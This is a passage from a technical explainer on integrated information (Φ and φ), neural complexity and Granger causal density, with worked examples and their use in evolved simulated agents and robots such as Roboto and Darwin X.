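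Tononi suggested that blue seems more like red than like a trumpet blast because effective information is higher between groups of visual neurons than between visual and auditory ones. He offered the networks as illustrations and didn't test the claim on measured brain connections. Neither network contains a loop, but each counts as a single complex, and so would be slightly conscious if the theory is right. The procedure adds the influence in the two directions, so a network can count as a complex even if the influence in one direction is zero.

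### Simulating the anatomy of consciousness

Tononi then built small networks to resemble parts of the brain and calculated their complexes. He describes the network with the highest score as similar to the thalamocortical system (the cortex and thalamus).

| Network | What it stood for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight units with wiring optimised for Φ | thalamocortical system | Φ = 74 bits |
| The same amount of connection, spread evenly | loss of specialisation | Φ = 20 bits |
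| The same amount of connection, in separate modules | loss of integration | Φ = 20 bits per module |
| Three modules of eight strongly linked units | cerebellum | three complexes, 20 bits each |
| Three groups, one linked both ways to the other two | higher, visual and auditory areas | one main complex, 61 bits |
| The same three groups with the auditory group deactivated | attention directed away from sound | smaller main complex, 57 bits |

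In the networks with the highest Φ, each unit had a different pattern of connections, and activity could travel from any unit to any other. Tononi argued that the cortex and thalamus combine specialised areas with extensive links between them, whereas distant patches of the cerebellum hardly interact. In his view, this would explain why the cerebellum contributes little to consciousness.

Tononi gave similar explanations for other parts of the nervous system. Adding several separate input pathways to a main complex barely changed its Φ, and adding output pathways didn't change it at all. Each pathway exchanged little information with the rest, so the pathways belonged only to larger complexes with very low Φ. He took the inputs to represent signals from the retina, which can determine what a person sees without contributing directly to the experience. People who lose their retinas as adults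 still dream in vivid images. Cutting the links between two simulated hemispheres split one large complex into two smaller ones, which fits his view of split-brain patients.

These simulations show that the theory can give a consistent account of several facts, including some that activity levels alone don't explain. They are weak tests of the theory, because Tononi already knew which brain structures matter for consciousness when he built the models. The cerebellar network, for example, got a low score because he built it from separate modules. A real test would need independent measurements of how strongly the parts of each structure influence one another, and he acknowledged that precise predictions would require much better knowledge of cortical anatomy.

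### Capacity and the silent brain

Neural complexity depends on the activity a researcher records, so the same network can score high one day and low another. Capacity Φ instead depends on how units would respond to every possible signal, so the exchange pair has a Φ of 1.06 bits whether it is in state 00 or 01, and would still have it if the pair somehow stayed in 00 for an hour.

A network's capacity to integrate information can change without any change in its wiring. Cortical neurons stay active in slow-wave sleep, but in computer models that Tononi describes, the sleeping network responded the same way to different disturbances, while the waking network responded to each one differently. Because the range of responses shrinks in sleep, Φ should fall sharply.

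Tononi accepts that, under this definition, a brain in which no neuron was firing, but every neuron was ready to respond differently to different signals, would be conscious, "perhaps that nothing was going on". He also concludes that a brain would be unconscious if electrodes made each neuron fire exactly as it does in a conscious person while something blocked all the synapses, because no part of the brain could affect another.

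He defends this by arguing that physics already treats some quantities as dispositions. Mass, for example, can be described as the resistance a body would offer to a force, and a body has mass even when nothing is pushing it. He also imagines someone who wakes from a coma for one second. The person is conscious for that second but has no time to go through a large repertoire of states, so consciousness must depend on the range of states available.

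The coma example makes it plausible that a system can be conscious without visiting its other possible states. It doesn't show that a system could be conscious with no activity at all, because the person's neurons are firing during that second. The comparison with mass shows only that a disposition can be a legitimate physical quantity, and whether experience is a disposition is the point in dispute. Someone who thinks experience depends on what neurons actually do can accept the comparison and still deny that a silent brain could be conscious. The claim also can't be tested by asking for a report, because a silent brain couldn't give one.

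Capacity Φ also stays constant as long as a network's wiring and responsiveness do, so it can't show whether the network is more conscious at one moment than at another.

### The 2008 version: information about the past

Balduzzi and Tononi (2008), in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, replaced the capacity with a quantity that depends on the system's current state. They used networks of simple units, mostly binary, whose next outputs depend only on their present inputs. This quantity measures how much information a system's current state gives about its previous one, and how much of that information the parts can't provide separately.

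The calculation starts with the a priori repertoire, in which every possible previous state is equally likely. The system's current state and its rules eliminate some of these states. To find out which, the researcher sets the system to each possible state in turn and records how often it produces the current state. This gives the a posteriori repertoire, the probabilities of the possible previous states given the current one. The information that the whole system generates is the entropy of the a priori repertoire minus that of the a posteriori repertoire. Balduzzi and Tononi call this quantity effective information, but it differs from the 2003 quantity of the same name.

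Their introductory example has three AND gates, each of which fires only if the other two both fired one step earlier. There are eight possible previous states, so the a priori repertoire has 3 bits of entropy. State 001 can only have come from 110, so entering 001 generates 3 bits. State 000 could have come from any of four states, so it generates only 1 bit. If the units always fire or fire at random, the current state rules out no previous states and generates no information.

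To find φ, the researcher calculates an a posteriori repertoire for each part separately, treating input from the rest of the system as noise, and combines these repertoires by multiplication. φ is the relative entropy, a measure of how much one probability distribution departs from another, between the whole system's repertoire and the combined one:

φ = Σ p log₂(p/q)

Here p is the probability that the whole system assigns to a previous state, q is the probability that the combined parts assign to it, and the sum runs over all previous states. The calculation uses the weakest partition, again after normalisation. Unlike the 2003 procedure, it allows partitions into more than two parts and includes the undivided system as a candidate. If the undivided system is selected, φ equals all the information the whole system generates.

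### The exchange pair again

Suppose the exchange pair is in state 01, so A is 0 and B is 1. The earlier table of transition probabilities gives the chance that each previous state would lead to 01: 0.81 for 10, 0.09 for 00, 0.09 for 11 and 0.01 for 01. These add up to 1, so they are also the probabilities of the previous states. Their entropy is 0.94 bits, compared with 2 bits at the start, so the pair generates 1.06 bits of information.

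A's state alone gives no information about A's previous state, because it came from B and the calculation treats B as noise. The same is true of B. Taken separately, the two parts therefore leave all four previous states equally likely, so all the information belongs to the whole system and φ = 1.06 bits. The other three states give the same result, which matches the 2003 value. If the copies were perfect, φ would be 2 bits.

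If two units each copy their own previous state, also with 10% errors, the pair's current state provides just as much information about its past, 1.06 bits. But each unit provides half of this information by itself, so the combined repertoire of the parts is identical to that of the whole, and φ is zero.

| System, with 10% copying errors | C_N | Φ (2003) | Information about the past | φ (2008) |
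|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange pair | 0 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Two units that copy themselves | 0 | 0 | 1.06 | 0 |
| Two unconnected exchange pairs, as one system | 0 | 0 | 2.12 | 0 |

The two versions of phi treat redundant copies differently. If A and B copy each other perfectly and a third unit perfectly copies A, the three units have a Φ of 1 bit in the 2003 version. In the 2008 version, their φ is zero because B already reveals A's previous state, so the third unit adds nothing. In one of the 2008 examples, three copying units join the three AND gates. The gates alone generate 3 bits of integrated information, but all six units together generate none.

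### Activity, replay and wiring

Balduzzi and Tononi used small networks, in which a unit fires if it receives at least two spikes, to examine how φ changes with activity. On average, φ was low when every unit was silent, zero when every unit was firing, and highest in between. They compared the two extremes to coma and generalised seizures. They then altered the rules of one eight-unit network so that it kept switching between low and high activity, roughly as the cortex does in slow-wave sleep. Its φ rose when a few units were firing but repeatedly collapsed to nearly zero.

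The low score for silence depends partly on the type of unit. If the three AND gates are replaced with OR gates, which fire if either input fired, silence generates 3 bits of information about the past and full activity only 1. Balduzzi and Tononi argue that cortical neurons are more like AND gates because they need many active inputs to fire, which is reasonable as a first approximation. Under the 2003 definition, a brain's silence had no effect on its score. Balduzzi and Tononi's silent networks typically had only a little φ, which came from the previous states that remaining silent ruled out.

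Another experiment compared two networks with identical outputs. In both, four units repeatedly counted from 0 to 15 in binary. When the units did this by responding to one another, φ was either 4 bits or 0.19 bits, depending on the current state. When each unit instead replayed its own stored list of outputs, φ was always zero. The researchers then scrambled the order of the 16 states, which required denser wiring and more complicated rules, and φ was 4 bits in every state.

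The results for different kinds of wiring broadly agreed with those of 2003:

- An eight-unit network of AND gates, optimised for one particular state, reached 3.75 bits. Its wiring was varied and contained several feedback loops.
- In a network of four-unit modules with weak links between them, each module had a φ of 1.2 bits, while the whole network had only 0.7 bits.
- A homogeneous network, in which every unit follows the same rule and each unit sends identical connections to all the others, can't average more than 1 bit, however large it is.
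- In a tree-shaped network with no feedback, φ was 0.3 bits when all units were silent and 1 bit when all were firing. The single unit at the top was the bottleneck.
- An n × n grid of XOR gates, which fire if exactly one of two inputs fired, had a φ of n bits.

A million XOR gates in a grid would therefore generate 1,000 bits. Balduzzi and Tononi call this an inefficient way to get high φ, but it means that a very simple, repetitive machine can have arbitrarily high φ, which is awkward for anyone who takes φ to be the quantity of consciousness.

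They also studied Hopfield networks, in which activity settles into one of a few stored patterns. In an eight-unit network, φ was lowest in the stored patterns, where every part supported the current state and could rule out most alternatives by itself. φ was high in "tense" states that fit the connections within pairs of units but conflicted with the connections between pairs. They then used a genetic algorithm to find a network that could sustain high φ. Over 800 time steps, its φ ranged from 0.25 to 2.9 bits and was above 1.1 bits 70% of the time, compared with about 0.3 bits for a Hopfield network that stayed near a stored pattern.

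These networks had at most a dozen or so units, and for most of them the researchers examined only bipartitions, to save computing time. They say it is unclear whether the findings hold for larger networks. The number of partitions grows so fast with network size that they considered exact calculation infeasible for parts of the human brain, and researchers such as Gamez, who wanted to study sizable artificial networks, had to take shortcuts.

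### Process, capacity and the choice of units

Balduzzi and Tononi say that φ measures a process, because a system generates integrated information only as it moves from one state to the next. This made it possible to calculate φ at each moment of a simulation. But φ is a process measure in a different sense from neural complexity, because the a priori repertoire contains every state the system could be in, including states it never enters. A network's history affects φ only through the current state. The 2008 version therefore keeps part of the 2003 idea of capacity, and calculating it still requires intervening in the system or knowing its rules completely.

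It also requires deciding what counts as a unit. Balduzzi and Tononi describe two components, each with 2ⁿ possible outputs, where one component copies the other. If each component is a single unit, φ is n bits. If each component consists of n binary elements, and each element interacts only with its counterpart, the system is n separate pairs and φ for the whole is zero.

In another example, one unit fires only if all eight of its inputs fire. When it fires, φ is 8 bits, but if the same unit is built from two-input AND gates, φ is 1 bit. The paper analyses a system in terms of its elementary components, but leaves to later work when a component counts as indivisible. Neurons in a simulated network are usually formulas that take many inputs at once, so treating each neuron as one component or several could change φ greatly.

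Researchers kept revising the theory after 2008. In *Integrated information theory* (2015), Tononi inferred the physical requirements for consciousness from axioms about experience. The measure in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2023) is the smaller of a system's integration over its causes and its integration over its effects. *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* (2026) adds a term for differentiation to that measure.

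## How does causal density work?

Calculating phi requires intervening in a system or knowing its rules. Causal density, like neural complexity, needs only a recording of the units' activity, but it can detect delayed influence like that in the exchange pair. It uses a test that the economist Clive Granger proposed in 1969, in which one series of measurements "causes" another if the first's past improves predictions of the second beyond what the second's own past allows.

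### Two predictions compared

To test whether B Granger-causes A, a researcher predicts A twice, using linear regression on earlier values (autoregression). The first equation uses only A's own past, and the second adds B's:

A(t) = a₁A(t−1) + … + a_pA(t−p) + e(t)

A(t) = a′₁A(t−1) + … + a′_pA(t−p) + b₁B(t−1) + … + b_pB(t−p) + e′(t)

The number of past steps, p, is the model order. The terms e and e′ are the prediction errors, and the regression picks the coefficients that make their variance as small as possible. The strength of the link is the log ratio of the two error variances:

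G(B→A) = ln [var(e) / var(e′)]

G is zero if B's past adds nothing, and 0.69 if it halves the error variance. The second equation always fits the recorded data at least as well as the first because it has extra coefficients, so even an irrelevant signal gives a G slightly above zero. The F-test, a standard significance test, checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce, given the number of extra coefficients and the amount of data.

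### Scoring the exchange pair

In the exchange pair, with its 10% copying errors, each unit is 0 or 1 equally often and so has a variance of 0.25.

With one past step in the model, A's own past doesn't help predict its new state, because A's last state went to B and A's new state comes from B, so the error variance stays at 0.25. If the regression also includes B's last state, the best prediction for A is 0.9 when B was 1 and 0.1 when B was 0, and the error variance falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. G is ln(0.25/0.09), or about 1.02.

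With two past steps, A's own past becomes useful for predicting its current state. B copied A's state from two steps ago and A then copied it back, so A's current state matches that earlier one whenever both copies succeeded or both failed, which happens 82% of the time. The error variance from A's own past is now 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.1476. Adding B's past still reduces it to 0.09, so G is about 0.49.

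| Past steps in the model | Error variance, own past | Error variance, both pasts | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 0.1476 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 3 or more | 0.1476 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

Both directions give the same values by symmetry. Both possible links are significant at either model order in any recording of reasonable length, so causal density is 1, the maximum. Its weighted version, which averages G over the possible links, is 1.02 or 0.49 depending on the model order.

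The lower figure fits Granger's question better. Much of what B's state reveals about A is copied from A's own state two steps back, which a one-step model doesn't include. The gap between the figures widens as copying gets more reliable. With 1% errors, the one-step model gives 3.23 and the two-step model gives 0.67.

Seth (2011) warns in *Granger Causal Connectivity Analysis*, the manual for his software toolbox, that different model orders can give different results on the same data. He recommends choosing the order with a statistical criterion that balances accuracy against the number of coefficients, then checking that the results hold at other orders. The two usual criteria, named after Akaike and Bayes, can give different orders. On the manual's demonstration data, the Akaike criterion gave three steps and the Bayesian criterion gave two.

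The exchange pair shows why the second piece of advice matters. These criteria assess the full model, which needs only one step because each unit's next state depends only on the other's present state. The equation that predicts A from its own past alone needs two. A researcher who followed the criteria would therefore usually pick one step and report 1.02. One remedy is to fit only the full model and derive from it mathematically how well A's entire past could predict A.

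If the copies were always correct, the test could not be computed. A pair that starts in 01 would alternate between 01 and 10 forever, so A's own past would predict A perfectly and B's past could not reduce the error. The test would then take the log of 0/0, which is undefined. Phi for this pair is 2 bits, its highest possible value. Granger causality requires some unpredictability, which a simulated network may not have unless its builder adds noise.

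### From two signals to a network

In a chain where A changes at random, B copies A, and C copies B, a two-signal test with at least two past steps finds a link from A to C, with a G of 0.53 if there are 10% copying errors. But A affects C only through B. To exclude such indirect links, the usual method for networks includes the past of every unit in both equations, except that the first equation omits the candidate cause. Once B's past is in both equations, A's past adds nothing to the prediction of C, and the link disappears.

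For N units there are N(N−1) possible directed links. If α of them are significant, the two versions of causal density are:

cd = α / (N(N−1))

cd_w = Σ G(j→i) / (N(N−1))

The sum runs over all ordered pairs, and both equations include the past of all other units. The chain has two significant links out of six, so its causal density is 0.33. The two-signal test would have given 0.5. The unweighted version always lies between 0 and 1, while the weighted version has no upper limit. *Explanatory Correlates of Consciousness* (Seth, 2009) describes the weighted version as a sum over the significant links instead of an average, so weighted scores from different papers may be on different scales.

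The manual's demonstration uses five artificial signals with known connections. The analysis recovered those connections. Five of the 20 possible links were significant, giving a causal density of 0.25. The weighted causal density was only 0.073, because the other 15 links contributed nothing.

The unweighted version also depends on how the researcher tests for significance. A network of 32 unconnected units has 992 possible links, and at the usual 5% threshold about 50 of them would appear significant by chance. Seth's toolbox therefore includes corrections, the strictest of which divides the threshold by the number of links tested. A longer recording can also increase the number of links found in the same network, because a link with a G of 0.01 would usually be missed in 100 time steps but almost always detected in 10,000.

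### Why both extremes score low

Causal density is meant to be high when units are coordinated enough to help predict one another and distinct enough that each adds information the others don't. A network with no connections scores zero, or close to it, because no unit's past helps predict another. So does a network whose units all move in lockstep, because each unit's own past already contains everything the others could add. A randomly connected network, in which each unit receives input from a different few, scores higher because its units carry different information and pass some of it on.

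A calculation with ten linear units shows how this happens and where it can fail. The units have independent noise of equal strength and no connections to themselves, and each unit's incoming weights add up to 0.9. If the model includes at least two past steps, a link of weight w has a G of ln(1 + w²). The same rule gives the exchange pair a G of ln(1.64), or 0.49, because a copy with 10% errors amounts to a weight of 0.8. The last column assumes a recording of 500 steps and the strict correction.

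| Wiring | G per link | Weighted causal density | Causal density |
|---|---|---|---|
| No connections | 0 | 0 | about 0 |
| Three inputs per unit, weight 0.3 | 0.086 | 0.029 | about 0.33 |
| Nine inputs per unit, weight 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | below 0.1 |

Splitting the same total weight over more inputs makes each link weaker, so most of the 90 links in the fully connected network fall below the threshold. If the units also receive a shared random input that makes up 99% of the noise in each, they become nearly identical and G drops to about 0.0001 per link.

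But the fully connected network with independent noise has 90 real links. A recording of 10,000 steps would be long enough to detect practically all of them, which would raise the network's causal density to 1, three times the score of the sparse network. Full connection therefore reliably gives a low score only if the units are nearly identical or if one uses the weighted version.

Seth reports a similar peak in Shanahan's spiking clusters, where causal density was highest at an intermediate strength of connection.

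Identical signals also cause a purely numerical problem. If one signal is a weighted sum of others, the regression has no unique solution, and the toolbox issues a warning. Seth suggests adding a little noise to each signal, which makes the regression solvable but slightly changes the system being measured.

Causal density doesn't depend on a network's weakest link, as phi does. *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data* presents this as an advantage, because a measure that uses all the interactions doesn't need to normalise partitions of different sizes, a step that can make Φ jump when connections change slightly. However, causal density doesn't show whether a network is in one piece. For example, two unconnected exchange pairs and a ring of four units, each copying the one before it, both have four of the 12 possible links. Both have a causal density of 0.33 and,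 with two past steps, a weighted value of 0.16.

### A claim about prediction

"Causal" in the name means only that one signal's past helps to predict another. Granger's test, unlike phi, involves no intervention, and the links it finds need not correspond to any physical mechanism.

Suppose a lamp flickers at random and two diodes face it. Diode A registers each flicker at once and diode B registers it one step late, each with 10% errors. A's past then helps predict B, with a G of 0.53, just as in the chain where A did affect C through B. But disconnecting A would not change B. If the researcher also records the lamp and includes its past in both equations, A's past no longer helps predict B. Without a recording of the lamp, nothing in the results shows that anything is missing.

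One proposed fix is partial Granger causality. An outside influence that reaches several units at once makes their regression errors correlated, and the method can partly remove that shared component. It wouldn't help with the lamp, because the two diodes respond to each flicker at different moments, so their errors at any one moment are unrelated. Seth says only that the technique offers some robustness to unmeasured influences. These influences are a bigger problem for brains than for simulations, where the researcher can record every unit and every input.

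Interventions can check a predictive claim, and *Causal connectivity of evolved neural networks during behavior* (Seth, 2005), which introduced causal density, used them to do this. Seth wanted to describe the interactions in a network without damaging it. He studied small networks optimised to control a simulated head and eye so as to keep a target in view, in environments of varying richness. He compared the causal density of networks that supported simple behaviour with that of networks that supported richer behaviour. His analysis also predicted the effects of removing parts of a network, which is evidence that the Granger links in these controllers tracked something the network used. The paper didn't test whether causal density is related to consciousness.

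### What the regressions assume

Linear regression detects only additive influences. Suppose units A and B change at random, and unit C switches on whenever A and B were in different states one step earlier. C depends completely on A and B together, but neither one's past correlates with C, so causal density is zero. The XOR grids that Balduzzi and Tononi used to produce very high φ consist entirely of units like C. Nonlinear versions of Granger causality exist, and here adding the product of A and B to the regression would be enough to find both links. But researchers seldom know in advance which products matter, and 32 units have 496 possible pairs.

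The manual recommends checking how much of the signals' variance the model explains, and treats less than about 30% as a warning. The model explains none of C's variance. It would also explain none of the variance of a truly random unit, so a low percentage is a reason for suspicion but doesn't identify the cause.

The regressions also assume that each signal is stationary, but only in the sense that its mean and variance stay constant over time. Two tests check for this, one assuming by default that the signal is non-stationary and the other that it's stationary, and they disagreed about one of the signals in the manual's demonstration data. A common fix is to analyse the changes in each signal from step to step, although links between changes are harder to interpret than links between the signals themselves. Another is to cut the recording into short windows. Barrett, Murphy and colleagues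 (2012) did this with electrical recordings from the scalp in *Granger Causality Analysis of Steady-State Electroencephalographic Signals during Propofol-Induced Anaesthesia*, and dealt with bias using permutation tests, which compare the result with those from shuffled data. Windows also show how interactions change over time, which suits a theory about a shifting core of neurons.

Spikes pose a different problem because autoregression is designed for signals that vary continuously. The simple fix is to replace each spike with a bump that starts at the spike and then decays, like half of a bell curve. A full bell curve would start to rise before the spike, so an effect could seem to come before its cause. Smoothing is a form of filtering, which can distort the results. When Seth filtered the demonstration signals to keep only the frequencies around their main rhythm, the filtering badly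 disrupted the pattern of links. Using as many as 75 past steps reduced such distortions but didn't remove them. A more principled fix is to replace the regression with a statistical model that predicts the timing of spikes directly.

*Granger Causality Network Reconstruction of Conductance-Based Integrate-and-Fire Neuronal Systems* applied the test to simulated neurons that accumulate input until they reach a threshold and fire, in order to compare Granger links with the neurons' actual connections. It describes the links as directional correlations.

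Network size limits all of these repairs. Each unit's equation has Np coefficients, so the whole model has N²p. With ten past steps, a 32-unit network has 320 coefficients per unit and 10,240 in total, and a 1,000-unit network has ten million in total. The recording must have many more time steps than each unit has coefficients, which conflicts with the advice to use short windows. Half a second sampled 1,000 times a second gives 500 time steps, hardly more than the 320 coefficients per unit in the smaller network. Researchers can ease this problem by assuming that most coefficients are zero, by fitting one model to many repetitions of the same task, or by analysing fewer units, though the omitted units then become unrecorded influences, like the lamp.

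## What did the measures find in simulated agents and robots?

A network of a few dozen units is small enough for most of the calculations described so far. If the network also controls a body, researchers can compare its score with its behaviour. From 2004 onwards, Seth, Edelman, Sporns and others recorded the activity of simulated agents and robots during tasks, and asked whether more capable behaviour went with higher complexity or causal density. Later researchers asked the same about phi. Whether the measures are related to useful behaviour is a separate question from whether a network is conscious.

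### A head and an eye that follow a target

Seth and Edelman (2004), in *Environment and behavior influence the complexity of evolved neural networks*, evolved networks to control a simulated head and eye so that the gaze moved to a target and stayed there, a task called target fixation. Each network had 32 units and 256 connections. Sporns, Tononi and Edelman had evolved networks of the same size in 2000 by selecting for complexity. Seth and Edelman instead selected for behaviour and calculated complexity afterwards.

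Seth (2007), in *Causal networks in simulated neural systems*, gives the fitness function:

F = t_fix + 0.25(35 − d̄)

Here t_fix is the proportion of time the gaze was on the target, and d̄ is the average distance between where the head pointed and where the gaze pointed. Both points moved over a square plane 100 units wide whose opposite edges join up. Perfect alignment of head and gaze adds 8.75 to the score. Two random points on this plane are about 38 units apart on average, so pointing the head at random would lower the score by a little under 1 point. The second term therefore rewards networks that move the head and eye together instead of moving only the eye, but nothing in the formula rewards complexity.

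Some networks evolved in simple conditions and others in complex ones, with differences in both the environment and the phenotype, meaning the properties of the simulated body. Seth and Edelman then calculated C(X), an approximation to neural complexity that takes less computation. They calculated it from the activity each network produced while controlling the head and eye, and again from the activity that random noise evoked in the network.

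A network in an eventful environment could score higher just because its sensors receive more varied input, since C(X) counts dependence from any source, as the diodes and lamps showed. Noise controls for this by giving every network the same kind of input, so the score under noise reflects the wiring. Seth and Edelman concluded that C(X) can be selectively sensitive to the neural activity behind rich adaptive behaviour. But the score during behaviour also includes whatever the target, head and eye contribute, so a higher score can't be credited to the network alone.

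Seth returned to this model in 2005 and calculated causal density for the ten units that served as sensors or motors, which have 90 possible directed links between them. *Causal connectivity of evolved neural networks during behavior* reports that the networks with richer behaviour had a stronger flow of influence from sensors to motors, as well as the denser links already described. The two groups also differed in which units were causal sources, which affect the rest of the network more than it affects them, and which were causal sinks, for which the reverse is true. C(X) can't reveal either difference, because mutual information has no direction.

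The regressions include only ten units and omit the other 22, which connect the sensors to the motors and to one another. If one of the omitted units drives two motor units with different delays, the earlier motor unit will appear to cause the later one, just as the lamp made one diode appear to cause another. The links therefore summarize how signals pass between sensors and motors, but can't be read as a wiring diagram.

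### Selecting for complexity and getting behaviour

If capable behaviour raises complexity, selecting for complexity might produce capable behaviour. Sporns and the robotics researcher Max Lungarella tested this in 2006 with a simulated arm. They selected its controllers for C(X) alone, with no reward for reaching, and the resulting arm could reach for a target.

This is a more demanding test than the head and eye, where complexity could have been a by-product of good control. A controller can raise C(X) in many ways, most of which presumably have nothing to do with reaching, so we need to explain why selection found a useful one. A likely reason is that an arm in contact with its surroundings changes its own sensory input. Coordinated movement makes signals from the arm and the sensors depend on one another much more than flailing does, so selecting for dependence among varied signals would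 favour coordinated movement.

*Mapping Information Flow in Sensorimotor Networks* (Lungarella and Sporns, 2006) provides evidence for the first half of this explanation. The main robot, Roboto, was a small humanoid with a camera in its movable head. Its arm held a red ball and was preprogrammed to jerk it to a new random position every ten time steps. A vision system found the most conspicuous patch of red and turned the head towards it.

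The researchers compared two conditions, each with five runs of 1,000 steps. In one, the camera's images controlled the head in real time. In the other, the head replayed a motor signal recorded earlier, so its movements had the same statistics but did not depend on where the camera saw the ball.

The intact connection lowered entropy in the part of the image near the centre of view and raised mutual information, multi-information and complexity there. All of these effects were significantly weaker when the head replayed its recording. By keeping the ball in the middle of the picture, the robot made its own input more orderly. The differences were modest, as the complexity map ranges only from 0.4 to 0.65 bits.

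Lungarella and Sporns calculated these measures on the pixels of a camera image from the robot Roboto. The image's complexity came from the ball and the movement of the head, which changed many pixels at once. Tononi used a camera as an example of a system without integration, so capacity Φ for the same pixels would be zero however well Roboto tracked the ball.

### How much of the score belongs to the task?

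Lungarella and Sporns used transfer entropy to find out which signals influenced which. Transfer entropy measures how much one signal's past reduces uncertainty about a second signal's next state, beyond what the second signal's own past does. It equals half of Granger's G for Gaussian signals, but it also detects nonlinear influence, which G misses.

Pixels and head movements each predicted the other one or more steps later. When the head replayed its recorded movements, the influence of the pixels on the head shrank or vanished. Some influence of the head on the pixels remained, because turning the head still shifted the picture. In this case a statistic computed from recordings agreed with the result of an intervention. Lungarella and Sporns nevertheless warn that recordings alone can't give the full causal picture, because there may be hidden common sources, and that interventions will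 ultimately be necessary.

They then varied how often the ball jumped without changing the robot or its control system. The table shows the peak transfer entropy from pixels to head movement over five runs.

| Time steps between jumps | Peak transfer entropy (bits) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.05 |

When the ball stayed still, no significant transfer entropy remained, even though the robot was looking at it perfectly. The same robot with the same skill could score anywhere between zero and 0.29 bits, depending on how much it had to correct for the ball's movement. Complexity and causal density are also computed from activity, so comparing two agents with them requires giving both the same amount to do.

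The body affects the score too. In a simulated wheeled robot called Madame, the researchers changed how densely the light receptors crowded towards the centre of the eye. The robot's behaviour stayed qualitatively the same, but transfer entropy between the image and the robot's movements was higher in both directions when the centre of the eye was more magnified. At every setting, movements influenced the image more than the image influenced movements.

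In a third robot, the four-legged Strider, learning redirected the flow of information. Strider walked around an enclosure with 12 red and 12 blue blocks and "tasted" the ones it approached. At first red blocks had a rewarding taste and blue ones an aversive taste, and the transfer entropy from red-sensitive pixels to the head peaked at 0.449 bits. After 3,000 steps the researchers swapped the tastes. By about step 4,000 blue had become the more attractive colour to the control system, and the flow from red pixels declined while the flow from blue ones rose to a peak of 0.412 bits. These figures come from one representative experiment of 8,000 steps. The camera and the blocks stayed the same throughout, so the change in flow reflected what the robot had learned.

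### Darwin X and the causal core

The largest of these early studies also examined learning. It used Darwin X, a mobile robot built at the Neurosciences Institute in California, where Edelman and Seth worked. A simulation with about 90,000 units and 1.4 million connections controlled the robot. It modelled the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, and the surrounding cortex. The robot had to find a hidden platform in a room with coloured markers on the walls, and could detect the platform only when on top of it. Researchers give rats a similar task in a pool of cloudy water.

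*Spatial navigation and causal analysis in a brain-based device*, by Jeffrey Krichmar, Seth, Edelman and others, reports that the robot's simulated hippocampus developed place units, which are active mainly when the robot is in a particular location, as some neurons are in rats. These units emerged as the robot explored and combined what it saw with its sense of its own movement. The researchers had made only minimal assumptions about the input.

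Signals from the cortex can reach the output side of the hippocampus directly, through the perforant path, or through a chain of relays inside the hippocampus called the tri-synaptic loop. The robot Darwin X had both routes, so researchers couldn't tell from its wiring which one it was using at any given time. Krichmar and his colleagues applied Granger's test to the activity of whole regions and found that the pathways carrying the influence shifted as the robot learned.

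Seth and Edelman then applied the test to individual units. A full causal density was out of the question, because 90,000 units have about 8 billion possible directed links. They asked instead which interactions had led to a particular output. Seth and Edelman, in *Distinguishing causal interactions in neural populations*, call the answer a causal core, the set of neuronal interactions that are causally significant for that output. To extract one, they did the following:

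1. Choose a reference unit whose activity is the output to explain.
2. Trace its physical connections back to the units that were active just before it, then trace those units' connections back in the same way, for several steps.
3. Test every connection found in this way for Granger causality, and delete those that aren't significant.
4. Delete the remaining connections that no longer lead to the reference unit.

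Suppose the reference unit, O, receives input from P, Q and R. P receives input from S and T, Q from S, and R from U. If only P→O, R→O, S→P and S→Q are significant in Granger's test, step 3 keeps those four of the seven connections. Step 4 then removes S→Q, which no longer leads to O because step 3 removed Q→O. The causal core is S→P, P→O and R→O.

Because the researchers tested only connections that existed, this method can't link two unconnected units the way Granger's test linked the diodes. It can still give a false result when two connected units share a source of input. It also requires a complete record of the wiring and activity, which only a simulation provides.

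The causal cores in Darwin X were small compared with the networks that the tracing produced, and they shrank as the robot learned. Seth and Edelman suggest that learning may have selected specific causal pathways from a diverse repertoire. This fits Edelman's theory of neural Darwinism, in which the brain first produces many varied groups of neurons and experience then strengthens the useful ones. But most learning rules strengthen some connections at the expense of others, so other theories would also predict shrinking cores.

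Differences in recording length could also have produced the effect. A longer recording lets the test detect weaker links, and the recordings ranged from 450 to 4,994 time steps. If a robot that knows the way finishes its runs sooner, its recordings will be shorter, and its cores will look smaller even if nothing else has changed. To check whether length mattered, Seth and Edelman split every recording in two and repeated the analysis, and Seth reports that the results were qualitatively the same. This answers much of the objection, though half of the longest recording is still much longer than the whole of the shortest.

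Removing parts of the target-fixation networks had the effects that Seth's causal analysis had predicted. This supports the method in a small network with a simple task, but it doesn't directly confirm any of the cores in Darwin X, whose networks were thousands of times larger.

A causal core is defined relative to one output, so every unit in Darwin X could have its own. This distinguishes it from the dynamic core in Edelman and Tononi's hypothesis, of which a brain has only one at a time. The shrinking causal cores are consistent with the finding that richer behaviour comes with higher causal density, because density takes in all the links in a group of units, while a core includes only the links that lead to one of them.

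### Does evolution raise the scores?

Seth and Edelman evolved the head-and-eye networks for a fixed task and compared the results of separate evolutionary runs. Later researchers used different agents and different versions of the measures, and tracked the scores from generation to generation.

| Agents | What they had to do | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Polyworld agents | survive and reproduce | C(X) |
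| Maze animats (2011) | find a way through a series of doors | several measures, including a version of the 2008 φ averaged over states |
| Maze animats (2013) | cross a maze as fast as possible | four measures, including one of irreducibility |
| Block-catching animats (2014) | catch some falling blocks and avoid others | integrated conceptual information, from the 2014 version of Tononi's theory |

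Polyworld is Larry Yaeger's simulated three-dimensional world, where agents with simulated vision can move, eat, fight and mate. Their genes specify the general layout of their neural networks, and the connections then change with experience. Agents that find food and mates leave offspring, with no separate fitness score.

Yaeger and Sporns found that the agents' complexity rose as they evolved. This could have happened even if complexity gave the agents no advantage, because early agents have simple networks, and random change has more room to make a simple network more complex than to make it simpler. Biologists call this kind of rise "passive" and a rise caused by selection "driven".

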